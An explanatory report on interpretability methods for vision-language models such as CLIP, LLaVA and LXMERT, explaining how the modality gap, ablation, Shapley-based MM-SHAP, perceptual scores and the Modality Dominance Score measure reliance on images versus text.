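# Measuring how the parts of a vision-language model rely on images and text

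## What are the parts of a vision-language model, and what would it mean for one to rely on images or text?

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Some match photographs with captions, and others answer written questions about a picture or describe it in prose. Researchers can score how much a model's answers depend on the picture and how much on the words, but such a score describes only the model's output. It doesn't show which internal parts respond to images, to text or to both. To find that out, researchers have to measure the parts themselves, which they have done mainly in models of two designs.

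A dual encoder has one network for images and another for text, and the outputs of both lie in a shared space. A decoder model is a language model that takes an image and text in one sequence and generates text. A photograph of a black cat in a white sink, with the caption "a black cat in a sink", is enough to show how each design works.

### The photograph in a dual encoder

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the standard dual encoder, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder turns the photograph into a vector (a list of numbers). Its text encoder reads the caption as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) between a start marker and an end marker, and the top layer's activations at the end marker represent the whole caption. A learned matrix then maps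 each encoder's output into the shared space, and CLIP rescales both vectors to length one. To measure how well the photograph and caption match, one multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Because both vectors have length one, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them.

For each training batch of N pairs, the objective raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false pairings. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion false pairings. The objective only requires the cat photograph to lie closer to its own caption than to the other captions, so images and texts can occupy different regions of the space.

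In practice, CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings (the usual name for these output vectors) lie in two completely separate regions, according to *Mind the Gap* (2022). This separation is now known as the modality gap. Plots in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) show the same two clusters in OpenAI's CLIP, in a CLIP from the organisation LAION and in a third model, FLAVA. Even matched image-text pairs are far apart in these plots. Several studies cited in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found perfect linear separability, which means that a single flat boundary can separate all the image embeddings from all the text embeddings.

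*Mind the Gap* reports that the gap between image and text embeddings exists even in models with random weights, because each encoder maps its inputs into a narrow cone and two random encoders produce different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the distance between them. So if a coordinate takes larger values for images than for text, that does not by itself show that training has specialised it.

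CLIP's image encoder receives no input from the caption, so all its activations depend only on the photograph. Asking which modality a part of CLIP relies on therefore makes sense only in the space that the two encoders share.

### The photograph in a decoder model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, a decoder model, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It uses a small two-layer network to connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model named Vicuna. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces an image through the model. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The image encoder produces one vector for each patch, and the two-layer network converts each into a vector of the width that the language model takes as input. The 576 converted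 vectors are the image tokens. They do not correspond to words, so the patches that show the cat do not become the vocabulary's vector for "cat". The text tokens, here the caption and perhaps a question about it, follow in the same sequence.

According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the image encoder and 32 in the language model. Neo and colleagues examine the language model because it holds more than 95% of the parameters.

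Within the language model each position in the sequence has its own vector, and every layer updates that vector by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, but a causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and on the positions before it. Since the photograph precedes the words, information flows from the image into the question and the answer and never back. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, point out the consequence for most current models, which also put the image before the question: the image positions hold only information from the image. (With the text in front of the photograph, it would be the image positions that received information from the text.)

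At the text positions, however, attention mixes information from the two kinds of token. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that information in the image tokens may pass into the language tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, measured how much of it passes. They gave InternVL2-76B, a larger decoder model, 80 photographs with the request "describe the image", and then cut chosen attention links in every layer. A second language model compared the objects in the new description with those in the original. The result is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when objects go missing and when new ones appear.

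Cutting the links from the image to the answer meant the answer could draw on the photograph only through the positions of the request. The descriptions still scored 0.4, which is better than it looks because noise in the judging limits the score to about 0.8 even when the cut makes almost no difference. The positions of the request's three generic words evidently held information about the main objects in the picture, but not the fine detail.

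Cutting the links from the image to the request instead reduced the F1 score to zero. In the examples that Kaduri and colleagues print, the model apologised that it could not describe images, or repeated "I'm sorry" endlessly. The zero may mean that the model had stopped attempting the task, so it cannot show that all the detail would have come through the request.

Counting where a component is active can therefore mislead in a decoder model. A neuron that fires on the word "cat" in the answer is active at a text position, but it may be firing because of the photograph. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) similarly distinguishes direct image access, which is attention from question or answer positions to image tokens, from image dependence, which is the change in accuracy when an experimenter blocks that attention. In its experiments, blocking attention from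 the current question to the image does not remove image information that the model stored during an earlier turn of the conversation.

### The components

*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) groups research on the insides of these models by whether it studies tokens, embeddings, neurons, layers or whole architectures. In this report, "component" means any internal part that researchers measure separately.

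A layer is one round of the update above, consisting of an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes its own weights over the positions it can attend to and outputs a weighted mixture of the information at those positions, so one head may draw mostly on image tokens while another draws on the question.

The feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. Each number between the two multiplications is the activation of a neuron. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as a row of the first matrix, which determines what the neuron responds to, together with the matching column of the second, which determines what it adds to the position's vector. LLaVA-1.5 7B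 has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in total (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*).

Some decoder models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them. LLaVA-1.5 has no experts.

An embedding dimension is one coordinate of an embedding, which in CLIP is a coordinate of the shared space. A sparse feature is a direction that may involve many coordinates. Researchers find sparse features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. These features are therefore part of the researchers' description of the model rather than components of the model itself.

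A circuit is a small set of connected components that is enough to perform a given task. Nikankin and colleagues build their circuits from whole attention heads and single neurons, and tie each component to a position in the sequence, so the same head can belong to a circuit at the question's positions but not at the image's.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a neuron "relies on images" may mean that it activates more strongly for images than for text (response selectivity), that its activation carries information from the image (content), or that removing or altering it changes the model's output (causal importance). None of these claims implies another, and much of the dispute over specialised components is about which of them a measurement supports.

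A coordinate in CLIP's shared space can be selective for images without being important for matching them to captions. Suppose that one coordinate has the value 0.5 for every photograph and 0.1 for every caption. Its value is five times as large for images, so the measure of selectivity classes it as an image dimension. But it adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the similarity of every photograph with every caption, so deleting it lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change which caption best matches a photograph. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length one then multiplies every score by the same factor, which also preserves the order.

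That example is idealised, and real embeddings only partly resemble it. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) fits the example: it found that only a few embedding dimensions drive the modality gap and that other factors typically affect performance more than the gap does. But *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reviews earlier attempts to remove the gap, either by shifting the average image and text vectors together or by projecting out the few directions responsible, and all but one of these attempts lowered cross-modal performance. A plausible reason is that the responsible dimensions also vary within each modality, for example from one picture to the next, so removing them discards information that the model uses. The constant coordinate proves only that a selective dimension can be unimportant, not that any particular one is.

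Information can also be present at the image positions without determining the model's answer. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, then examined the wrong answers. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. At each layer, the probe converts the vector at each image position into a ranking of the vocabulary, which shows whether the correct word (say "red", for a traffic light) ranks above its rivals. They estimated that the image positions held the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

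A probe can succeed through an accidental cue or miss evidence that is there. The team therefore derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the relevant object becomes more or less visible. An intervention gives some independent support to the interpretation that the information was mostly present and the model failed to use it. Increasing the model's attention to the object's region corrected errors at twice the rate where the probe had found evidence as where it had found none.

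Weak activation doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant either. Xu and colleagues label neurons as visual, text or multi-modal based only on their activations, and label those that respond weakly to both kinds of token "unknown". When they removed 14.6% of LLaVA-1.5's neurons, all from the unknown class, accuracy on 1,000 question-answering cases fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it to 54.3%, so the unknown neurons mattered less than average but still contributed to accuracy.

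### Ablation and activation patching

Testing whether a component is causally important requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means removing the component's contribution and comparing the output before and after. Each layer adds its results to a running vector, so an experimenter can remove the contribution of a single head or neuron and let the rest of the computation proceed.

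When researchers replace a component's value with zero, any damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information, because the later layers may never have seen a zero there in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average value instead. Neo and colleagues applied it to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, replacing selected tokens with an average image token computed over 50,000 images. They used an average image token because image tokens usually have much larger norms (vector lengths) than text tokens, so a smaller substitute would have stood out.

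Their results also show why the number of removed parts matters. They kept only photographs in which the model named an object correctly but failed to name it once noise covered the object. Replacing the tokens at the object's location and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, made the model drop the object from its description in 71.8% of cases. They also replaced the image tokens with unusually large norms, which earlier work had linked to global information about the picture. The model then dropped the object in only 5.1% of cases, and its answers to yes-or-no questions about the object did not change. This does not show that the large-norm tokens were dispensable, because there were only about three of them per image, too few for a fair comparison with the first test.

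Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run of the same model, instead of with an average. Suppose the photograph of the black cat is paired with a second one that is identical except that the cat is white, and the model is asked what colour the cat is in each. The experimenter records what one attention head produces in the run on the second photograph and copies it into the run on the first. If the model's score for "white" then rises relative to its score for "black", the head was carrying information that bears on the colour. If the scores don't change, the head may still help the model recognise that there is a cat, because the experiment can only detect information that differs between the two chosen photographs.

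Nikankin and colleagues use this kind of comparison to score components, but they approximate the scores because there are far too many components to patch one by one. To check whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, they leave it unchanged and overwrite everything outside it with activations from an input that has a different answer. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains.

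Neither method can show that a component specialises in images from an image task alone. Removing a head may lower accuracy as much on questions about written passages as on questions about photographs, in which case the head is needed for answering questions in general. A head is an image component in the causal sense only if removing it lowers accuracy more on the image task than on the text task.

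## What does a whole-model score measure, and what can it not see?

Researchers can ablate a model's input as well as its parts. They hide or replace the image or the text and measure how the output changes. The result is a whole-model attribution, a score of how much the output depends on each kind of input. Several such scores exist and can give conflicting results for the same model. LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about photographs, is a useful case because researchers have applied four of these scores to it.

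### Removing or replacing the image

The simplest method is the blank-image test, in which the model answers questions with no picture or a black one. On VQA, a standard set of questions about photographs, LXMERT normally answers 72.5% correctly. In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) report that accuracy falls to 31% when they delete the image and to 8% when they delete the question. They add that these figures reflect the task more than the model. A model can tell from the words "how many" that the answer is a number, but it can't tell from a photograph alone what someone wants to know about it.

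In recent results too, how much accuracy models keep without images depends heavily on the questions. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy from the text alone on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. But on the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the media and 6.6% without. Without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time, which is what lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers would produce. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared datasets directly and found that images raised models' accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical set, to 77.3 on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents.

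Accuracy without an image also needs to be compared with chance. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions fell from 94% to 50% without an image, where it answered "no" every time. Blacking out part of the image lowered accuracy only to 88% or 78%, depending on the severity.

Even if a model can genuinely answer a question without the image, it may still use the image when it has one. For example, a model may know that bananas are yellow but still read the colour from a photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats its comparison of answers with and without the image as a proxy for what the model did when it had the image.

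*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) replaces the image with a random one from the test set, so the model still receives a real photograph. The perceptual score for images is the accuracy with the right image minus the average accuracy with random ones, and the score for questions is calculated the same way. LXMERT answered 68.97% of VQA questions correctly with the right image and question, 36.46% with random images, and 27.41% with random questions. Its perceptual scores are therefore 32.51 for the image and 41.56 for the question, which suggests that it relies somewhat more on text.

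Gat and colleagues normalise these differences in two ways. To compare tasks, they divide by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On VQA, that answer is right 31.42% of the time, so the gap is 68.58 points and LXMERT's image score becomes 32.51 / 68.58, or 47.4%. To compare models of different accuracy on the same task, they divide by the model's own accuracy, which gives almost the same figure here.

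The score has exposed shortcuts. The model CSS held the record on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset with different typical answers in the training and test sets, designed to make guessing from the question fail. On yes-or-no questions, CSS scored 83.11% with the right images and 82.52% with random ones. It answered "yes" to 99% of questions beginning with "do", and "yes" was always the right answer to these questions in the test set. Gat and colleagues suspected that the extra training examples made for CSS had shifted the balance of answers. They trained an older model on the new answer labels without changing any image or question, and it came within 0.3 points of CSS.

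One weakness of the perceptual score is that it averages over all replacements. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swapping inputs within a class and swapping them between classes can have opposing effects, which cancel in the average.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, also recombine images and texts, but for a different purpose. They want to know whether a model uses the two inputs in combination or merely adds up separate evidence from each. A model of the additive kind has a score of the form

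f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

where t is the text and v the image. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), finds the additive predictions that lie closest to the model's own. It runs the model on every text with every image and replaces each original score with

(average for this text over all images) + (average for this image over all texts) − (overall average)

Suppose a model scores two photographs, one of a black cat and one of a white cat, against the captions "a black cat" and "a white cat". It gives 1 to each correct pairing and 0 to each wrong one. The average score is 0.5 for each photograph, for each caption and overall, so EMAP replaces all four scores with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. These scores can't separate correct pairings from wrong ones, because neither a photograph nor a caption is evidence of a match on its own.

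EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy on VQA from 70.3% to 40.5%, so about 30 points depend on combining the question with the picture. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%, well below the 40.5% that remains. On seven other tasks, mostly about social media posts, Hessel and Lee often found that EMAP caused little or no drop in performance, even where a complex model had outperformed a simple additive one. In those cases, the complex model's advantage came from something other than combining image and text.

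### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank object that the perceptual score is based on whether answers are right or wrong. If a model misreads a photograph and answers wrongly, it will probably also be wrong with a random photograph, so the measured difference is zero even though the original photograph determined the answer. The same happens when a model correctly judges that a picture of a dog does not match a caption about a cat, because "no match" is still the right answer without the picture or with a random one.

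MM-SHAP instead measures changes in the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to a match. It divides the credit for that output among the image patches and text tokens using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Let the input have n tokens, counting patches and words alike. For any subset S of them, let val(S) be the output when the model can see only the tokens in S. The experimenters hide a word by putting a mask token in its place, and a patch by setting its pixels to zero. Revealing token j changes the output by val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S), and the size of this change depends on which tokens were already visible. The Shapley value is a weighted average over all the possibilities:

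φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

where S runs over the subsets that do not contain j. The weight is the probability that, if one reveals the tokens one by one in random order, exactly those in S come before j. So φ_j is the average change on revealing j, taken over all orders.

In this example with invented numbers, the photograph of the black cat is a single patch and its caption is a single word. The probability of a match is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.3 with only the photograph visible, 0.2 with only the caption, and 0.9 with both. The photograph adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The caption adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

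With many tokens, MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values within each modality and computes the share of the text:

Φ_T = Σ |φ_j| over the text tokens

Φ_I = Σ |φ_j| over the image patches

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

In the example T-SHAP is 0.35 / 0.80, or 44%, and the image has the other 56%.

Taking absolute values makes a word that lowers the probability count as much as one that raises it. It also makes the total depend on how finely the input is divided. If a patch with a value of 0.3 splits into halves worth 0.5 and −0.2, its contribution grows from 0.3 to 0.7. To keep the comparison fair, Parcalabescu and Frank choose the patch size so that image and text have similar numbers of tokens, which in most of their examples means 16 patches. Because 40 tokens have more than a trillion subsets, they estimate the Shapley values from a sample. For n tokens they sample 2n + 1 subsets, which is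 81 for 40 tokens.

The 44% conceals something about the example. The photograph alone adds 0.2 and the caption alone adds 0.1, so 0.5 of the total 0.8 arises only when both are visible. Shapley values split that part equally between them. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates it separately for each pair of a patch and a word, as

val(both) − val(patch only) − val(word only) + val(neither)

which is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 here. With more tokens it averages this quantity over the subsets of all the others. A positive result means that the patch and the word reinforce each other, and a negative one that they overlap or conflict.

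In 2022, Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF, which has two encoders like CLIP's followed by layers that combine their outputs. On VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models notice one altered phrase in a caption, the text's share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed over whether such models generally neglect the image or the text, and according to these results it depends on the model.

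A model's text share also depends on the input. LXMERT's was 35.5% for photographs with their own captions, 62.8% for photographs with random captions and 51.5% for VQA questions. Calling LXMERT a visual model therefore describes its behaviour on only some inputs. The VQA figure also differs from the perceptual score, which indicated more reliance on the question. The two results need not conflict, since the text share measures shifts in the output and the perceptual score counts answers that turn from right to wrong.

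One comparison supports measuring reliance separately from accuracy. LXMERT chose the right caption over the altered one in 69.2% of tests on counting small numbers. On tests that penalised models for favouring small numbers, its accuracy fell to 42.6%, but the text's share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%.

### From single answers to generated text

A decoder model writes one token after another, so each input token has a separate Shapley value for every token of the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extend MM-SHAP to this case. For each output token, they divide the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, so that all output tokens count equally. They then average these ratios over the answer and compute T-SHAP as before. The averaging keeps the signs, so an input token's positive ratio for one output token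 can cancel its negative ratio for another, leaving it with no measured contribution. Parcalabescu and Frank say they cannot certify that averaging is better than other options.

They tested four decoder models with 7 billion parameters each, using 100 examples from each dataset. On VQA the results were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after the answer | Text share, reasoning before the answer |
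|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

On GQA balanced, a dataset with weaker verbal cues, the text shares for answers were nearly the same, at 86%, 96%, 89% and 84%. The image matters more when the models explain their answers, though by only two points for mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank regard the larger differences as an inconsistency, because a model that hardly used the image to reach its answer then uses it to justify that answer.

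A model can have a text share of 85% and still depend on the image. Hessel and Lee report that models given only the question reach about 44% on VQA, so mPLUG-Owl3 could hardly have got 86% right without using the images. Its text share is probably high because the question determines what the model has to do. For example, without the word "colour", the probability of "black" falls sharply even if the photograph clearly shows a black cat. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the high text shares come from the models' training and architecture or from verbal cues in the test questions.

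The score also depends on the method. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) separates the contributions within the models' internal representations. For BLIP, LLaVA and PaliGemma, it attributes around 55% of the contribution to text on VQA and GQA. The two studies tested different sets of models, but their results differ by 30 points or more, so it is unsafe to quote either percentage without naming the method.

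Other recent work treats each modality as one player instead of dividing it into tokens, so the result no longer depends on the number of patches. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) hides all the image tokens, all the text tokens or both, and measures the drop in the log-probability of the answer. With two players, exact Shapley values need only these few runs. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) does the same for vision, audio and text, but corrupts the inputs instead of hiding them and uses accuracy as the payoff. On its synthetic data, Gemini 2.5 gained 0.26 in accuracy from intact text and 0.18 from intact vision. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection about wrong answers applies to this score too, because it is based on accuracy.

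### Three small networks

Scores that work by changing the input cannot show how a model divides the work among its parts. Three networks small enough to calculate by hand illustrate this. In each, a number v stands for the image, a number t stands for the text, and two hidden units, h1 and h2, feed the output. Hiding an input means setting it to zero.

In network A, one unit carries the image (h1 = v), the other carries the text (h2 = t), and the output is their sum, v + t. Revealing the image adds v to the output whether or not the text is visible, so the image's Shapley value is v. The text's Shapley value is likewise t. If v = 3 and t = 1, the text share is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%.

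Network B has two identical mixed units, h1 = h2 = (v + t)/2, and its output is again h1 + h2 = v + t. The calculation for A used only the output, so B's text share is also 25%, even though A has one unit specialised for images and one for text, and B has no specialised units.

In network C the units are h1 = v + t and h2 = v − t, and the output is (h1 + h2)/2 = v. Revealing the text never changes the output, so the text's Shapley value is zero and C scores as wholly visual. But both units respond to the text. When t rises by 1, h1 rises by 1 and h2 falls by 1, and the changes cancel in the output.

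| Network (v = 3, t = 1) | h1 | h2 | Output | Text share | Output with h1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | v = 3 | t = 1 | v + t = 4 | 25% | t = 1 |
| B | (v + t)/2 = 2 | (v + t)/2 = 2 | v + t = 4 | 25% | (v + t)/2 = 2 |
| C | v + t = 4 | v − t = 2 | v = 3 | 0% | (v − t)/2 = 1 |

Ablating a unit reveals the difference that the text share does not show. Without h1, A's output no longer depends on the image but depends on the text as before, whereas B's output keeps half its dependence on each. C's output becomes (v − t)/2, which depends on the text, although the original output did not. Its Shapley values are 1.5 for the image and −0.5 for the text, so the text share rises from zero to 25%.

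Replacing the image with a blank or random one would not distinguish A from B either. Nor would EMAP, which leaves the outputs of all three networks unchanged because they are additive. A component can also respond to both modalities without any interaction in Hessel and Lee's sense, as B's units do, since they only add the two signals.

The general reason is that these scores depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. Every term in the Shapley formula is an output, val(S), for some partly hidden input. Two networks therefore get the same scores if they give the same output for every input, including partly hidden inputs as well as ordinary photographs and sentences. This argument doesn't apply to methods that work from internal representations, such as the one that put the text at 55%.

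*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property implementation invariance and requires it of a good attribution method. It argues that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so two networks that always produce the same output for the same input should receive the same attributions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that networks which compute exactly the same function may still differ greatly in their first layer. It therefore criticises a method whose scores depend on that layer, because they may reflect unimportant details of the model's structure. However, someone who wants to know whether a model has specialised parts is studying that structure, which an invariant score excludes by design.

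### What the output can settle

A component's activation can't replace these scores because it doesn't show whether a prediction used the image. Both units of network C respond to the text, so someone looking only at activations would wrongly conclude that C uses text. They could also wrongly conclude that a network uses the image, since a unit can respond to every image without affecting the output. Hiding each input in turn gives the right result in both cases.

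Whether a model's output depends on the image is often also the question that matters in practice. A hospital that wants software to read scans needs to know whether the diagnosis would change with the scan, and it has little reason to care which neurons are involved. The gain of 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM is a reason not to treat high accuracy on a medical benchmark as proof that the diagnosis would change. Researchers can also test outputs when the developer keeps the model's internals private, as with the commercial models in *MIRAGE*, where outsiders cannot record neuron activations.

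The two kinds of measurement can be combined. *Mirage Probes* compares a model's answers with and without the image, and labels each answer given with the image by whether it resembles the one given without it. It then tests whether that label can be predicted from the model's internal representations. A positive result links a pattern inside the model to a difference in behaviour, but does not show that the pattern causes the difference.

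*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its Modality Dominance Score from MM-SHAP. MM-SHAP measures how much each modality contributes to a model's predictions, whereas the Modality Dominance Score describes how individual dimensions of an embedding respond to images and to text.

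## How is the modality of a single embedding dimension scored?

A dual encoder places images and text in a shared space, so researchers can compare the values of a single embedding dimension for images with its values for text. They have used two methods. One, from research on the modality gap, compares the average values. The other, the Modality Dominance Score, compares the absolute values.

### From the modality gap to single dimensions

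*Mind the Gap* defines the modality gap as a difference between two averages:

Δ = (mean image embedding) − (mean text embedding)

The length of Δ is 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. The largest possible length is 2, since all the embeddings have length one.

Δ has one coordinate for each embedding dimension, and the squares of these coordinates add up to the square of the gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* found that most dimensions had nearly the same average for images and for text, while a few had very different averages. Two of those few were enough to separate all the image embeddings from all the text embeddings. If a gap of 0.82 were instead spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the two averages would differ by only 0.036 in each.

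The same study then set dimensions to zero one after another, starting with the largest difference, and rescaled the vectors each time. The gap gradually closed, but the model's performance dropped sharply and recovered only in part. An invented example in the paper shows how removing a dimension can hurt performance. An image has the embedding (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The image's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the right caption and 0.975 with the wrong one. Without the first coordinate, the similarities are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption matches better. The first coordinate is 5 for both captions, but after rescaling to length one it is 0.9996 for the right caption and 0.946 for the wrong one, and removing it discards this difference, which favoured the right caption.

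These few dimensions also don't account for the whole gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reports that removing them from CLIP's embeddings reduced the distance between the two averages from 0.72 to 0.22, but a linear classifier could still tell images from text with perfect accuracy. Subtracting each modality's own average from its embeddings instead reduced the distance to zero, and the classifier then did no better than chance.

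Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the random starting weights of the two encoders, but later experiments suggest that this is not the main cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) trained a CLIP model starting with average image and text embeddings that coincided and modalities that no linear classifier could separate. After training, a linear classifier separated them perfectly. *Two Effects, One Trigger* also observed a gap emerge in a model that started without one, and attributes it to an imbalance of information. A caption mentions only a little of what its picture shows, so the image encoder lacks the information to select the parts it needs to encode.

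To test this explanation, the researchers trained small CLIP models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes, such as colour and thickness. The gap was smaller when the captions named more attributes, and training could close it when they named all five. Models trained on real web images also developed larger gaps when the researchers deleted half or three quarters of each caption. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched training pairs and insufficient training.

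### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan and colleagues built on the finding about the few dimensions by giving every dimension a score. For each image-text pair, they calculate what share of the dimension's absolute activation comes from the image, and they average these shares over M pairs:

R(d) = (1/M) Σ |z_img(d)| / ( |z_img(d)| + |z_txt(d)| )

Here z_img(d) and z_txt(d) are the values of dimension d for a pair's image and text. The score would be 1 if only images activated the dimension and 0 if only text did. Yan and colleagues used around 15,000 pairs from a dataset of captioned web images.

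With three invented pairs, the calculation for one dimension is as follows.

| Pair | Image value | Text value | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 |

The score is the average of the three shares, 0.60. The third pair barely activates the dimension but counts as much as each of the other two. Summing the absolute values before dividing would give 0.141 / 0.184, or 0.77.

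Yan and colleagues sort the dimensions into groups using the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the scores. They call a dimension image-dominant if its score is above μ + σ, text-dominant if it is below μ − σ, and cross-modal if it lies in between. The dimension in the example is image-dominant if μ is 0.50 and σ is 0.04, but cross-modal if μ is 0.58 and σ is unchanged.

Each label therefore depends on how a dimension's score compares with those of the model's other dimensions. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the dimensions will be above the upper limit and about 16% below the lower one, however small the differences between scores. The rule would label some dimensions image-dominant and others text-dominant even if their scores differed only because of which pairs happened to be chosen.

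Although Yan and colleagues present the score as a finer version of the measure in *Mind the Gap*, the two can disagree completely. Suppose that one dimension is 0.03 for every image and −0.03 for every text. It separates the modalities perfectly, but its Modality Dominance Score is 0.5 because the absolute values are equal. Suppose that another alternates between 0.06 and −0.06 for images and between 0.02 and −0.02 for text. Both averages are zero, so it contributes nothing to the gap, but its score is 0.75. (Yan and colleagues restate the older measure as a difference between the average lengths of image and text embeddings. For embeddings of length one, that difference is always zero.)

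To see what the dimensions represent, they picked two at random from each group and looked at the images and texts that activated them most. One image-dominant dimension responded to repetitive patterns and the other to watery blue scenes. The text-dominant dimensions responded to sentences about affectionate couples and to strongly emotional language. The cross-modal dimensions responded to people doing things and to outdoor scenery. These examples fit the labels well, but six dimensions are too few to show that the groups differ in general.

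### The ablation test

Yan and colleagues tested the groups by ablation in CLIP ViT-H/14, a large version of CLIP with 1,024 embedding dimensions. They set all the dimensions in a group to zero, then used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to categorise images or texts from COCO based on the altered embeddings. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen dimensions.

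| Dimensions removed | Number | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 0.750 | 0.702 |
| Random | 426 | 0.757 | 0.694 |
| Text-dominant | 554 | 0.760 | 0.683 |
| Random | 554 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Cross-modal | 44 | 0.769 | 0.712 |
| Random | 44 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The results have the form of a double dissociation, since removing each group harms its own task more than the other. Without the image-dominant dimensions, accuracy falls by 2.6 percentage points on images and 1.1 on texts. Without the text-dominant ones, it falls by 1.6 points on images and 3.0 on texts. (The paper prints the drop of 1.6 points as 1.0%, which makes the contrast look larger than the accuracies imply.)

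However, these effects differ very little from those of random removal. Removing the image-dominant dimensions lowers the score on images by 0.7 points more than random removal does, which would be seven answers on a test of 1,000 images. It lowers the score on texts by 0.8 points less. Removing the text-dominant dimensions lowers the score on texts by 1.0 point more than random removal does, and the score on images by 0.4 points less.

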